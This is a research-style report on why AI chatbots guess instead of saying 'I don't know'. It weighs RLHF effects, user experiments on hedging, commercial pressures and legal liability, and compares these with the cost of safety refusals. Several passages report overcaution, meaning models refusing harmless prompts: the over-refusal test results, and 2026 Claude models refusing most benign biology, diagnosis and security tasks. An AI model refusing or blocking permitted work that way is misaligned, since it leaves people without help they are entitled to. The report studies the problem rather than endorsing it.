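The researchers also showed that developers could correct the bias without collecting new ratings. They trained the reward model further on existing pairs of answers, so that it learned to reward high confidence in answers people had chosen and low confidence in answers they had rejected. On school mathematics problems, a version of Llama 3 trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower than one trained in the usual way, and accuracy 2.7 points higher. From October 2024, developers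 had a published, inexpensive method for making RLHF models less overconfident. The method corrects stated confidence, but the researchers did not test whether it makes a model more likely to abstain.

These studies give fairly good evidence that RLHF made the assistants of 2022 to 2024 sound more confident, but less evidence that it made them abstain less often. In Kirichenko and colleagues' trial of Tülu 3, training on preferred answers mostly improved abstention. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released models that abstain often, so raters' dislike of abstention can't have determined how often the companies' models answer.

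A model trained only on ratings like those in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would probably stop abstaining almost entirely, as Wei and colleagues' models did under the two-value reward. Llama-3.1-8B made about two-thirds fewer errors with TruthRL than under that reward, so user ratings could explain at most about two-thirds of such a model's errors. The true share is probably much lower, because developers combine ratings with other rewards and can instruct raters to check facts. None of these studies measures how much weight companies gave to ratings and to other rewards.

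### Hedged answers

A hedged answer might spare users both a confident guess and the disappointment of no answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedged answers with 404 people in the United States, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For some, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Another group had no AI but could look things up.

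| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Participants' answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made participants less likely to repeat the AI's errors, but also made them want to use the system less. One participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't reduce participants' desire to use the system, but their effects on agreement and accuracy were smaller and not statistically significant. A company concerned about losing users would therefore have reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they may protect users less. Kim and colleagues didn't ask how satisfied people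 were with each reply, so their results can't be used in the formula with Nahar and colleagues' ratings.

The researchers added hedges at random to right and wrong replies, so the hedges carried no information about which replies were right. They probably helped mainly because the AI was wrong half the time, which made any extra distrust useful. An impersonal hedge reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI got right, and increased it from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong. On these figures, random hedging improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 43% of the time. A more accurate chatbot would need to hedge selectively, on the answers most likely to be wrong, which requires the same confidence signal as selective abstention.

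People can make good use of hedges that carry information. Zhou and colleagues had groups of 25 people play a quiz about little-known capital cities with an AI helper. For each of 50 questions, players could rely on the helper's answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or look it up for no points. They learned immediately whether each decision was correct. When the helper expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time.

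In another version, the helper expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Players made correct decisions only 86% of the time on later questions, where its wording was reliable, so the false confidence continued to harm their decisions. In a third version, the helper expressed doubt about five right answers. Players recovered fully, making correct decisions 98% of the time once the wording became reliable. False confidence would lose a developer more trust than excessive caution if users of real chatbots got such prompt feedback, but most do not.

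The same researchers found that people relied on answers expressing neither doubt nor certainty about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on answers expressing certainty. A chatbot can therefore mislead people without claiming to be sure. The GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 rarely expressed doubt unless asked to. When asked to indicate their confidence, they expressed certainty more often than doubt, and 47% of the answers they gave with certainty were wrong.

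Moderate hedging may even please users. In an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model. Players whose helper expressed medium uncertainty reported more trust and satisfaction, and played better, than those whose helper expressed high or low uncertainty. This held whether or not the helper was accurate. But a word game has little in common with a question about a medicine or a legal deadline, where the user can't just try again.

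More detailed signals of doubt aren't necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty to people making decisions with its help. Showing uncertainty for individual pieces of words made people agree with the model more often but no better at detecting its errors. Rating the uncertainty of the whole answer made them less confident in their final decisions. When the display showed uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

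If users mind hedging so little, their dislike of abstention can't fully explain why chatbots stated guesses as facts. Developers could have given users an answer with a suitable hedge. But they would have had to overcome the bias against expressions of doubt in their training data and find hedges that matched the model's chance of being right.

### Whether users leave

A person who dislikes an abstention may still keep using the chatbot. None of these experiments followed people over weeks or months to see whether they stopped using a chatbot that had abstained or one that had misled them. Nahar et al. and Kim et al. asked people whether they wanted to use the system, but only after a single session with a system they did not need.

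To measure the effect on retention, a company could randomly give some customers a more cautious version of its chatbot and compare how many in each group were still using it several months later. Records of ordinary conversations are a poor substitute because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users write next but reveal little about what users believe or later decide. A user may stop writing after a false answer because they believed it, or after an abstention because they looked up the answer or switched to a competitor.

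## Whether abstention makes a product harder to sell

About a week after OpenAI published its 2025 paper, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield predicted that the proposed remedy would ruin ChatGPT. Writing in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Xing accepted that tests reward guessing but argued that consumers reward it too. If ChatGPT answered only when its confidence passed a threshold, Xing wrote, it might say "I don't know" to 30% of queries. Users who expect an answer to everything would leave for rivals whose chatbots kept guessing. Xing added that estimating confidence would take extra computing power on every query.

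Xing makes an exception for fields such as chip design, where a mistake can cost millions and buyers will pay for caution. Xing's argument therefore applies mainly to consumer chatbots.

### What the 30% rests on

Xing called 30% a conservative estimate, based on the paper's analysis of factual uncertainty in training data. But that analysis doesn't estimate how many queries a chatbot would decline. The closest figure in OpenAI's paper is the 20% in its hypothetical example about birthdays, which covers only one kind of fact and errors before post-training. To turn that figure into a share of queries declined, Xing would have needed to know how often people ask about such facts and how high the confidence threshold for answering would be.

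People use ChatGPT for many things besides looking up facts. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of consumer conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up nearly 80%. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. That category includes questions about people, places and things, but also shopping and recipes.

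OpenAI has since recalculated these figures from a larger sample, and its latest update, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five messages seek information, and that this share has grown less than the earlier data showed. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, accounts for 28.1% and writing for 21.4%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026).

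Given these shares, 30% looks too high. Even if ChatGPT declined every request for information, it would also have to decline more than a third of requests for practical guidance to reach that figure. The table shows less extreme cases. Its last column uses the message volume from July 2025, when about 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each.

| What ChatGPT declines | Share of all requests | Abstentions per user per week |
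|---|---|---|
| 30% of information requests | 6% | 1.5 |
| 63% of information requests (GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA) | 13% | 3 |
| 30% of information and practical requests | 14% | 4 |
| 30% of all requests | 30% | 8 |

The second row is probably too high for a leading model, because OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that its own models tended to get wrong, while many everyday questions have well-known answers. Some users would also be far from the average. Someone researching family history would see far more abstentions than someone who mostly asks for help with emails, and might well leave even if the typical user hardly noticed them. OpenAI's data exclude business accounts, so the table applies only to individual plans.

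### Looking the answer up instead

A chatbot with web access can search for answers that its model can't supply. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o alone. With search, a developer would have to choose between a wrong answer and an abstention on only 10 of every 100 questions, instead of 62.

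SimpleQA makes search look more effective than it is, because its questions have answers that people can find online. A search won't help with a fact that nobody has published, and it can return a page that is wrong. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, regularly contained errors and statements that their cited sources didn't support.

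Xing's argument fits the early years of chatbots better. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 without web access, and OpenAI did not open its search feature to all logged-in users until December 2024. For much of that time, most users had a chatbot that could only answer from memory or decline.

ChatGPT still doesn't search every time. MediaPost reported in 2026 that Semrush, a marketing software company, had found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled varied between 15% and 66.3%. Searching takes time and costs money, so when a chatbot guesses at something it could have looked up, the reason may be that its developer was saving on searches, not that the developer feared it would seem unhelpful.

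### Whether users would leave

Xing's own evidence comes from an air-quality project in Salt Lake City. People paid less attention to its displays when readings were flagged as uncertain than when they were shown with confidence, even if the confident readings later proved wrong. This fits the low ratings that Nahar and colleagues' participants gave to abstentions. But people who look at a display less often won't necessarily cancel a subscription, and these displays still showed the readings they flagged as uncertain.

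The complaints about GPT-5 might seem to be better evidence. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and other older models. It had advertised GPT-5 as about 45% less likely than GPT-4o to make a factual error when both could search the web. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

However, OpenAI had changed several things at once. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and gave shorter replies, and that the company had removed a model they were attached to. Paying customers also objected to new message limits. A new system that chose between faster and slower models for each request broke down on launch day, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Abstention is very unlikely to have been the main complaint, because GPT-5 attempted about 93% of SimpleQA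 questions in a later experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Users did not leave in large numbers either. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that October, 100 million more than in the summer.

Anthropic's growth is harder to reconcile with Xing's prediction. In the same experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only about 67% of the questions, while the models from Google, OpenAI and xAI all attempted at least 93%. Yet Anthropic said that its annualized revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $14 billion in February 2026. Its customers are mainly businesses, and many buy Claude to write software, where questions like SimpleQA's seldom arise. They may have accepted the abstentions or never seen them. Either way, a company could set a general-purpose model to decline many factual questions and still sell it very successfully.

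Rivals would gain from guessing only if users preferred their guesses. A user who asks two chatbots the same question and gets a date from one and "I don't know" from the other will probably favour the first, unless they check the date. The first company to make its chatbot more cautious therefore risks losing users, a risk it would avoid if all the companies did so at the same time. Xing's argument is strongest here, because most chatbots have a free version and switching takes seconds.

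Advertising may add to the pressure to answer. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, only to users of its two cheapest plans, Free and Go. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that about three-quarters of requests on the Free plan are unrelated to work. When a free user gives up after an abstention, OpenAI now loses some advertising income as well as a possible subscriber. Advertising can't explain guessing before 2026, and no public evidence links it to ChatGPT's answer rate since.

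### The price of estimating confidence

Xing is right that some ways of estimating confidence are expensive. The technique that Kalai and colleagues tested on four leading models needs three calls to the model for every answer, a 200% increase. But a company wouldn't need to check requests to polish a letter or draw a picture. If it checked only requests for information, which are a fifth of the total, the number of calls would rise by about 40%.

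The probes that Zhang and colleagues used take less computing than repeated sampling. A model that has learned in training to abstain, such as GPT-5-mini, needs no separate check, and "I don't know" takes less computing to write than a page of invented detail. Companies have also accepted much larger computing costs to get better answers from reasoning models, which can write thousands of words of working before they reply. Computing costs might have ruled out repeated sampling in a free chatbot in 2023, but they don't explain why a company would avoid abstention altogether.

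### Buyers for whom errors are expensive

Some customers have good reason to pay for fewer errors. A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose a client or face a fine, so the lawyer's break-even confidence is high.

To test what such customers were getting in 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to three commercial research tools that search a legal database before answering. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published their paper, *Hallucination-Free?*, in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or failed to back up what it wrote. The table gives approximate percentages of all questions, and the last column is calculated from the first and third.

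| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Accurate, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 79 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 56 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 63 | 17 | 54 |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49 | 8 | 43 | 53 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI avoided errors mainly by leaving questions without a proper answer, partly because it draws on a smaller collection of practical guides that didn't cover many of them. The answers it did give were hardly more reliable than GPT-4's. A law firm that compared the two tools would have no reason to choose the one that declined more.

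Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered accurately more often than Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. Thomson Reuters owned both products, so it was selling lawyers one tool that answered freely and another that often didn't answer. These results describe software from 2024, and the vendors have since replaced the underlying models. The results also include no sales figures, so they can't show whether customers preferred more answers or fewer hallucinations.

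Vendors of legal AI evidently believed that lawyers would pay for reliability. LexisNexis marketed Lexis+ AI with a promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, although the promise covered only the links to real cases and not the claims about them. In August 2023, when O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt* that some researchers considered hallucination unfixable, the president of Jasper, which sells AI-written advertising copy, instead described hallucinations as a bonus because customers got ideas from them.

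Low hallucination has since become a selling point for general models too. OpenAI used it to promote GPT-5, and coverage of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 presented it as one of the model's attractions. But buyers who want fewer errors may not want a model that abstains more often. A developer can reduce errors by improving the model's knowledge or search, as Lexis+ AI's results suggest, without learning how many abstentions customers will tolerate.

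### Who pays when an answer is false

Courts have imposed financial penalties for some false AI answers, usually on the people who relied on them. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases involving material invented by AI, according to *The New York Times*. The count includes cases in which people represented themselves and leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often legal research tools hallucinate. But it gives lawyers a strong reason to ask how often those tools do.

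Businesses that put a chatbot in front of customers can be liable as well. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites Air Canada's chatbot as an example of harm from hallucinations. The chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. That sum is trivial for an airline, but a company with millions of customers could face many such claims. Having the chatbot refer the passenger to an agent would have cost Air Canada almost nothing.

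The developers of general chatbots have had less to fear from lawsuits. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Such a ruling gives developers a reason to put a general warning on every page, which doesn't lower the answer rate.

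A German court took a stricter view of Google a year later. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich granted an interim injunction over an AI Overview that had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The official text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), treats the overview as Google's own content and holds the company directly liable, so Google couldn't rely on the protection that European law gives search engines and hosts for material written by others.

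The court had three reasons for denying Google host privilege for AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews use their own wording, they contain claims that appear in no source, and victims would have no legal remedy if the court treated the overviews as ordinary search results. The second reason directly concerns hallucination, since a victim can't ask a website to remove a claim that no website made.

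This moves some of the cost of an error from the person harmed to the company that could prevent it. A search engine also loses little by abstaining, because it can leave out the overview and still show its usual links. Chow's reading machines had a similar fallback, because an operator could handle the documents they rejected.

The immediate incentive is still small. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but the injunction only bars it from repeating the false claims about the publishers. Google could comply by showing no overview for searches of their names, without making its model more cautious about anyone else. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that the company will contest the decision. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court ruled on AI search answers only days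 later, and SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, writes that the two courts took different approaches. The law in Germany is therefore unsettled, and a ruling from 2026 can't have influenced how developers trained earlier models.

### Losses that have happened and losses that people predict

The commercial losses on public record come from false answers. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Reuters reported that an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained an error about a space telescope. Investors were also comparing Bard with a rival product from Microsoft, so the error probably wasn't the only cause. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for an Australian government report that contained invented references. Deloitte bore that loss, rather than the developer of the model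 it had used.

The losses from abstention are predictions, and neither Xing nor Kalai and colleagues name a product that lost customers because it said "I don't know" too often. Such losses would also be harder to see than those from hallucination, because an invented court case makes the news and a user who stops using an unhelpful chatbot doesn't. A company may have found in private tests that abstention drives people away, or it may have assumed so without testing. The assumption alone would have been enough reason to keep answer rates high.

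The premise is most plausible for free, general-purpose chatbots before web search became common. Their users could switch to another chatbot for free and seldom checked answers, and most errors did them little harm. The premise is much weaker for legal research and other work where mistakes harm the customer, although even lawyers have little use for a tool that leaves most questions unanswered. In web search, a company can decline to summarise the results and still show them to the user.

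For consumer chatbots that can search, fear of losing customers through abstention explains only part of the remaining errors. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, GPT-4o didn't answer 62 of every 100 questions correctly from memory, but search supplied a right answer to 52 of those 62. A developer could have avoided errors on those 52 without more abstentions, so at most about a sixth of the 62 involved a choice between guessing and declining. That share would be higher for questions whose answers are hard to find online, and it could have been nearly 100% for the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

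## Whether refusing toxic requests was cheaper

The first version of ChatGPT, in November 2022, already declined many requests for offensive or dangerous material. If companies avoided abstention because of its cost, these safety refusals must have been cheaper. For either one, the total cost is

share of requests declined × average loss per request declined.

Refusing toxic requests could have displeased users less overall than saying "I don't know" because people seldom make such requests, because they mind these refusals less, or for both reasons.

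### How common toxic requests are

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. They ran two automatic toxicity detectors on the users' messages. One flagged 6.05% of the messages and the other 8.12%, but both flagged only 3.73%. At least one detector flagged 10.46%. The researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true share may be close to 10%.

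WildChat probably overstates the share of toxic messages for an ordinary product, because its users paid nothing and needed no account. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), collected from a website where people compare models, 5% of conversations contained at least one flagged message. Zhao and colleagues estimated from a small sample that 3.08% of users' messages in that collection were toxic. Even that figure may be too high for paying customers. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as test sessions, in which people often tried adversarial and explicit prompts first.

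*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection, gives a similar figure. It contains 142,808 conversations that people shared through public links between April 2023 and October 2025. The detector that flagged 6.05% of messages in WildChat flagged 2.9% in *ShareChat*, ranging from 1.3% on Perplexity to 4.0% on Grok. People are unlikely to publish their most embarrassing chats, so this figure is probably too low.

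Toxic requests also seem to come from relatively few people. In WildChat, 211 users pasted in "Narotica", a prompt designed to get around the safety rules, a total of 3,903 times, or about 18 times each on average. The moderation tool flagged 88.5% of the toxic messages as sexual. A company that sells an office assistant loses little by turning these users away, but one that sells a romantic companion would be refusing some of its main customers.

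Requests for information are more common than toxic requests in most collections. They make up about a fifth of ChatGPT messages and 39.6% of requests in ShareChat, though only 6.3% of a WildChat sample were factual questions. But a model is unsure about only some of them. If ChatGPT declined 15% of requests for information, that would be about 3% of all requests, similar to the toxic share in ShareChat. Rarity alone therefore makes refusing toxic requests less disruptive to users than abstaining only if the model would have to abstain often.

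### How people vote on refusals

The best evidence on the loss per refusal comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a program that classified the rest, with 88% accuracy on a test set. Its categories included refusals on ethical grounds, refusals that cited the model's own limits, such as having no access to current gold prices, and replies that attempted the task but added a warning.

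| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Answer with a warning about the model's limits | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

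Ethical refusals won half as often as refusals for lack of ability. After Pasch adjusted for the models, the type of opposing reply, and the length and relevance of both replies, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points, and a refusal for lack of ability lowered it by 21.4. On this evidence, people disliked ethical refusals more than admissions of inability, which is the opposite of what the premise requires.

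Refusals for lack of ability are only a rough substitute for abstentions. Most people accept that a chatbot without internet access can't quote today's gold price, but they may be less forgiving if it doesn't know when a famous battle took place. Nahar and colleagues' participants, who asked everyday questions, rated unexplained abstentions almost as low as possible. The two kinds of refusal were also responses to different prompts, and Pasch couldn't observe why people voted as they did.

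Voters were somewhat more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was clearly harmful. These refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt, and 7% if it hadn't. But 70% of them were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Many of the refusals that voters disliked may therefore have been unnecessary.

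### Multiplying the two

The table uses Pasch's figures to calculate the total votes lost to each kind of refusal per 1,000 replies. The last row is hypothetical. It assumes that requests for information make up a fifth of a chatbot's traffic, that the chatbot abstains on 30% of them, and that each abstention loses as many votes as a refusal for lack of ability.

| Replies declined | Number per 1,000 | Wins lost for each | Wins lost per 1,000 |
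|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals, all prompts | 26.6 | 0.375 | 10.0 |
| Ethical refusals, flagged prompts only | 8.0 | 0.375 | 3.0 |
| Refusals because of the model's limits | 32.1 | 0.214 | 6.9 |
| Abstaining on 30% of information requests | 60 | 0.214 | 12.8 |

The models' actual safety refusals cost more in total than refusals for lack of ability. If developers had limited safety refusals to prompts the moderation tool flagged, the cost would have fallen by about 70%, to less than a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical abstentions. But the tool misses some harmful prompts, so part of that saving would have come from answering requests the models were right to refuse.

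The last row is also uncertain. A chatbot loses less than 0.214 of a win by abstaining when voters would have recognised its answer as false. And a chatbot that declined only 1.4% of all requests for lack of knowledge would lose no more votes than one that refused only the flagged prompts.

### Whether people stop after a refusal

A lost vote on a testing website costs a company nothing directly. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what people did after a refusal, using conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The method relies on chance variation in a model's responses. In one example, ten conversations opened with the same request for an episode of a series based on the Disney film *Encanto*, in which one character hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. When a model refuses some matching prompts and complies with others, comparing what users do next is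 close to an experiment.

Kireyev compared refused and answered requests with similar wording and a similar risk score, and checked whether the user sent another message. There was enough data for 13 combinations of model and conversation source. In seven, a refusal made users significantly less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, although some estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

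The loss was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, then fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For comparison, between 36% and 41% of people sent another message after the November version answered their requests. The loss also depends on who is asking. When GPT-4o refused a request, the loss was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

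People who want forbidden material may keep asking after a refusal. After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused requests in the risky sample, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained text repeated or escalated the request. A company that counts messages could mistake these repeated requests for satisfaction.

People who sent risky prompts to Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points. The rest of it was due to the kind of prompt that drew refusals.

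These results cover only the next message in a conversation, from users who were often testing the models, and they don't fully separate safety refusals from other kinds. They are still better evidence of a commercial cost than any available for abstention. Kireyev suggests applying the method to other features that vary by chance, including hedging. A company could use it on its own logs to compare "I don't know" with a guess.

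Some users switch to another model when one refuses their request. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same kind of comparison website to estimate that strict moderation by commercial models lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. The commercial models still kept larger market shares because their answers were better. Developers therefore lost some demand by refusing, mainly for prompts that many of them didn't want to answer.

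### Softer refusals and the training signal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight exchanges with a chatbot. The requests sounded neutral, but the researchers gave each participant a good or a bad reason for making them. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for material to offend people. The chatbot complied fully, refused flatly, refused and explained why, suggested a safer topic, or gave general information without usable detail.

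Participants preferred full compliance to every alternative, and the motive they had been given made almost no difference. They rated flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance, meaning general information without usable detail, lowered ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as a flat refusal did. However, participants were role-playing, and the replies contained nothing harmful. People might be more willing to accept a refusal when the alternative is real instructions for making poison.

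The researchers then scored the same styles of reply with five publicly available reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. When the request came with a malicious motive, several of them ranked flat refusal first. They often ranked partial compliance last, although people liked it more than any other form of refusal. Training an assistant on such scores would teach it to refuse in the way users most dislike.

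In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that language models used as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did, but did not do the same for refusals for lack of ability. If developers used judges like these to train assistants, the judges' ratings would have offset users' dislike of safety refusals but not of abstentions. This may help to explain why safety refusals survived post-training. Neither study examined the private reward models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is unclear how much this affected the leading chatbots.

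### How developers reduced the cost

The earliest drawbacks of reducing toxicity came mainly from filtering and steering models rather than from refusals. In 2021 Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found that using these methods to lower a model's toxicity scores also made it worse at handling text about minority groups and text in their dialects. Albert Xu and colleagues reported the same year that such methods harmed a model's handling of African American English more than its handling of English associated with white speakers. The detectors behind these methods often mistook words that minorities use about themselves for abuse.

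The conflict with usefulness became more direct once companies trained assistants. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two goals conflicted. A model trained too hard to be harmless became evasive, for instance by recommending professional help in reply to mildly sensitive questions. Anthropic used both kinds of data to look for a balance, rather than leaving harmlessness to ordinary users' preferences. A developer could have treated abstention the same way, by paying raters to check facts and to favour "I don't know" over an error. This would have cost more, because a rater can recognise an insult by reading it but has to look up a date to check it.

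By 2023 over-refusal was common enough that researchers had built tests for it. XSTest, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them in one trial. OR-Bench, released in 2024 by Justin Cui and colleagues, applied the same idea to about 80,000 prompts. Models that refused more of its toxic requests also tended to refuse more of its harmless ones, which resembles the tradeoff between errors and over-abstention on factual questions.

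Developers responded to the complaints. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier versions had often refused unnecessarily and advertised the new models as much less likely to do so. OpenAI changed its training method in August 2025. Until then, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), it had trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. This worked badly for questions whose answers had both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's post announcing the change, also titled *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The person might be planning a holiday display or building a bomb.

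Under the new method, training rewards the most helpful reply that stays within the safety rules, whatever the user's intent. The model can explain a dangerous subject in general terms but leave out details that someone could use as instructions. This resembles partial compliance, the form of refusal that participants in Zheng and colleagues' study preferred. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse.

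A model that lacks a fact has fewer ways to limit the user's disappointment. It can sometimes give a less precise answer, such as "in the 1970s" when it lacks the exact year, or suggest where to look. But it can't supply the exact fact the user asked for, whereas a model answering the question about fireworks often has more information than it gives and can adjust how much to disclose.

### Refusals in 2026

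Developers have largely solved over-refusal on the older tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 5,914 harmless prompts from over-refusal tests to six current models and found results on the classic tests "close to saturated", leaving little room for improvement. These tests deliberately use prompts that look dangerous, so over-refusal should be rarer still in ordinary use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

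The situation is very different in biology and computer security, where companies fear that a capable model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes 12 harmless prompts about biological research, each submitted five times. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. On the full set of prompts, which also included riskier ones, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1%. A biologist who got these refusals could easily have found a model that would answer.

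*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused nearly every case in a test of rare disease diagnosis, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. Anthropic had planned to pass such blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, but this did not happen in any of the 1,945 refusals in these trials. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, it did happen on about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested the model before launch. When the handover works, the customer gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, much as a web search can replace an abstention.

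Safety refusals can also lower benchmark scores. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, only four of the 20 models refused any items, all of them Claude models. Anthropic's filters labeled 99.4% of these refusals as suspected misuse of computer security. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41% of the items and passed about 45% of those it answered, so its score falls to about 26% if refusals count as failures. Vals AI, another testing company, published a set of scores for Fable 5 that counted every refusal as a failure. On tests scored this way, a safety refusal lowers the score as much as an abstention does under plain accuracy.

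Anthropic seems to have reduced the problem since then. On the same *GlobeBench* items, Fable 5 refused 80% and its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%. Anthropic reported that the newer generation continued to help with harmless security tasks, but a 41% refusal rate on a simulation test suggests that its filters still blocked a lot of legitimate work.

### Other reasons toxicity may have been easier to reduce

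Many toxic replies could be fixed without refusing the request. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) studied two early chatbots, particularly their offensive replies to inoffensive messages. A developer can train a model to answer such messages politely, and the user loses nothing. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that requests for stories and invented dialogue produced more toxic replies than requests for information. A writer can usually do without a slur in a story, but a user who asks when something happened can't use an answer that omits the date.

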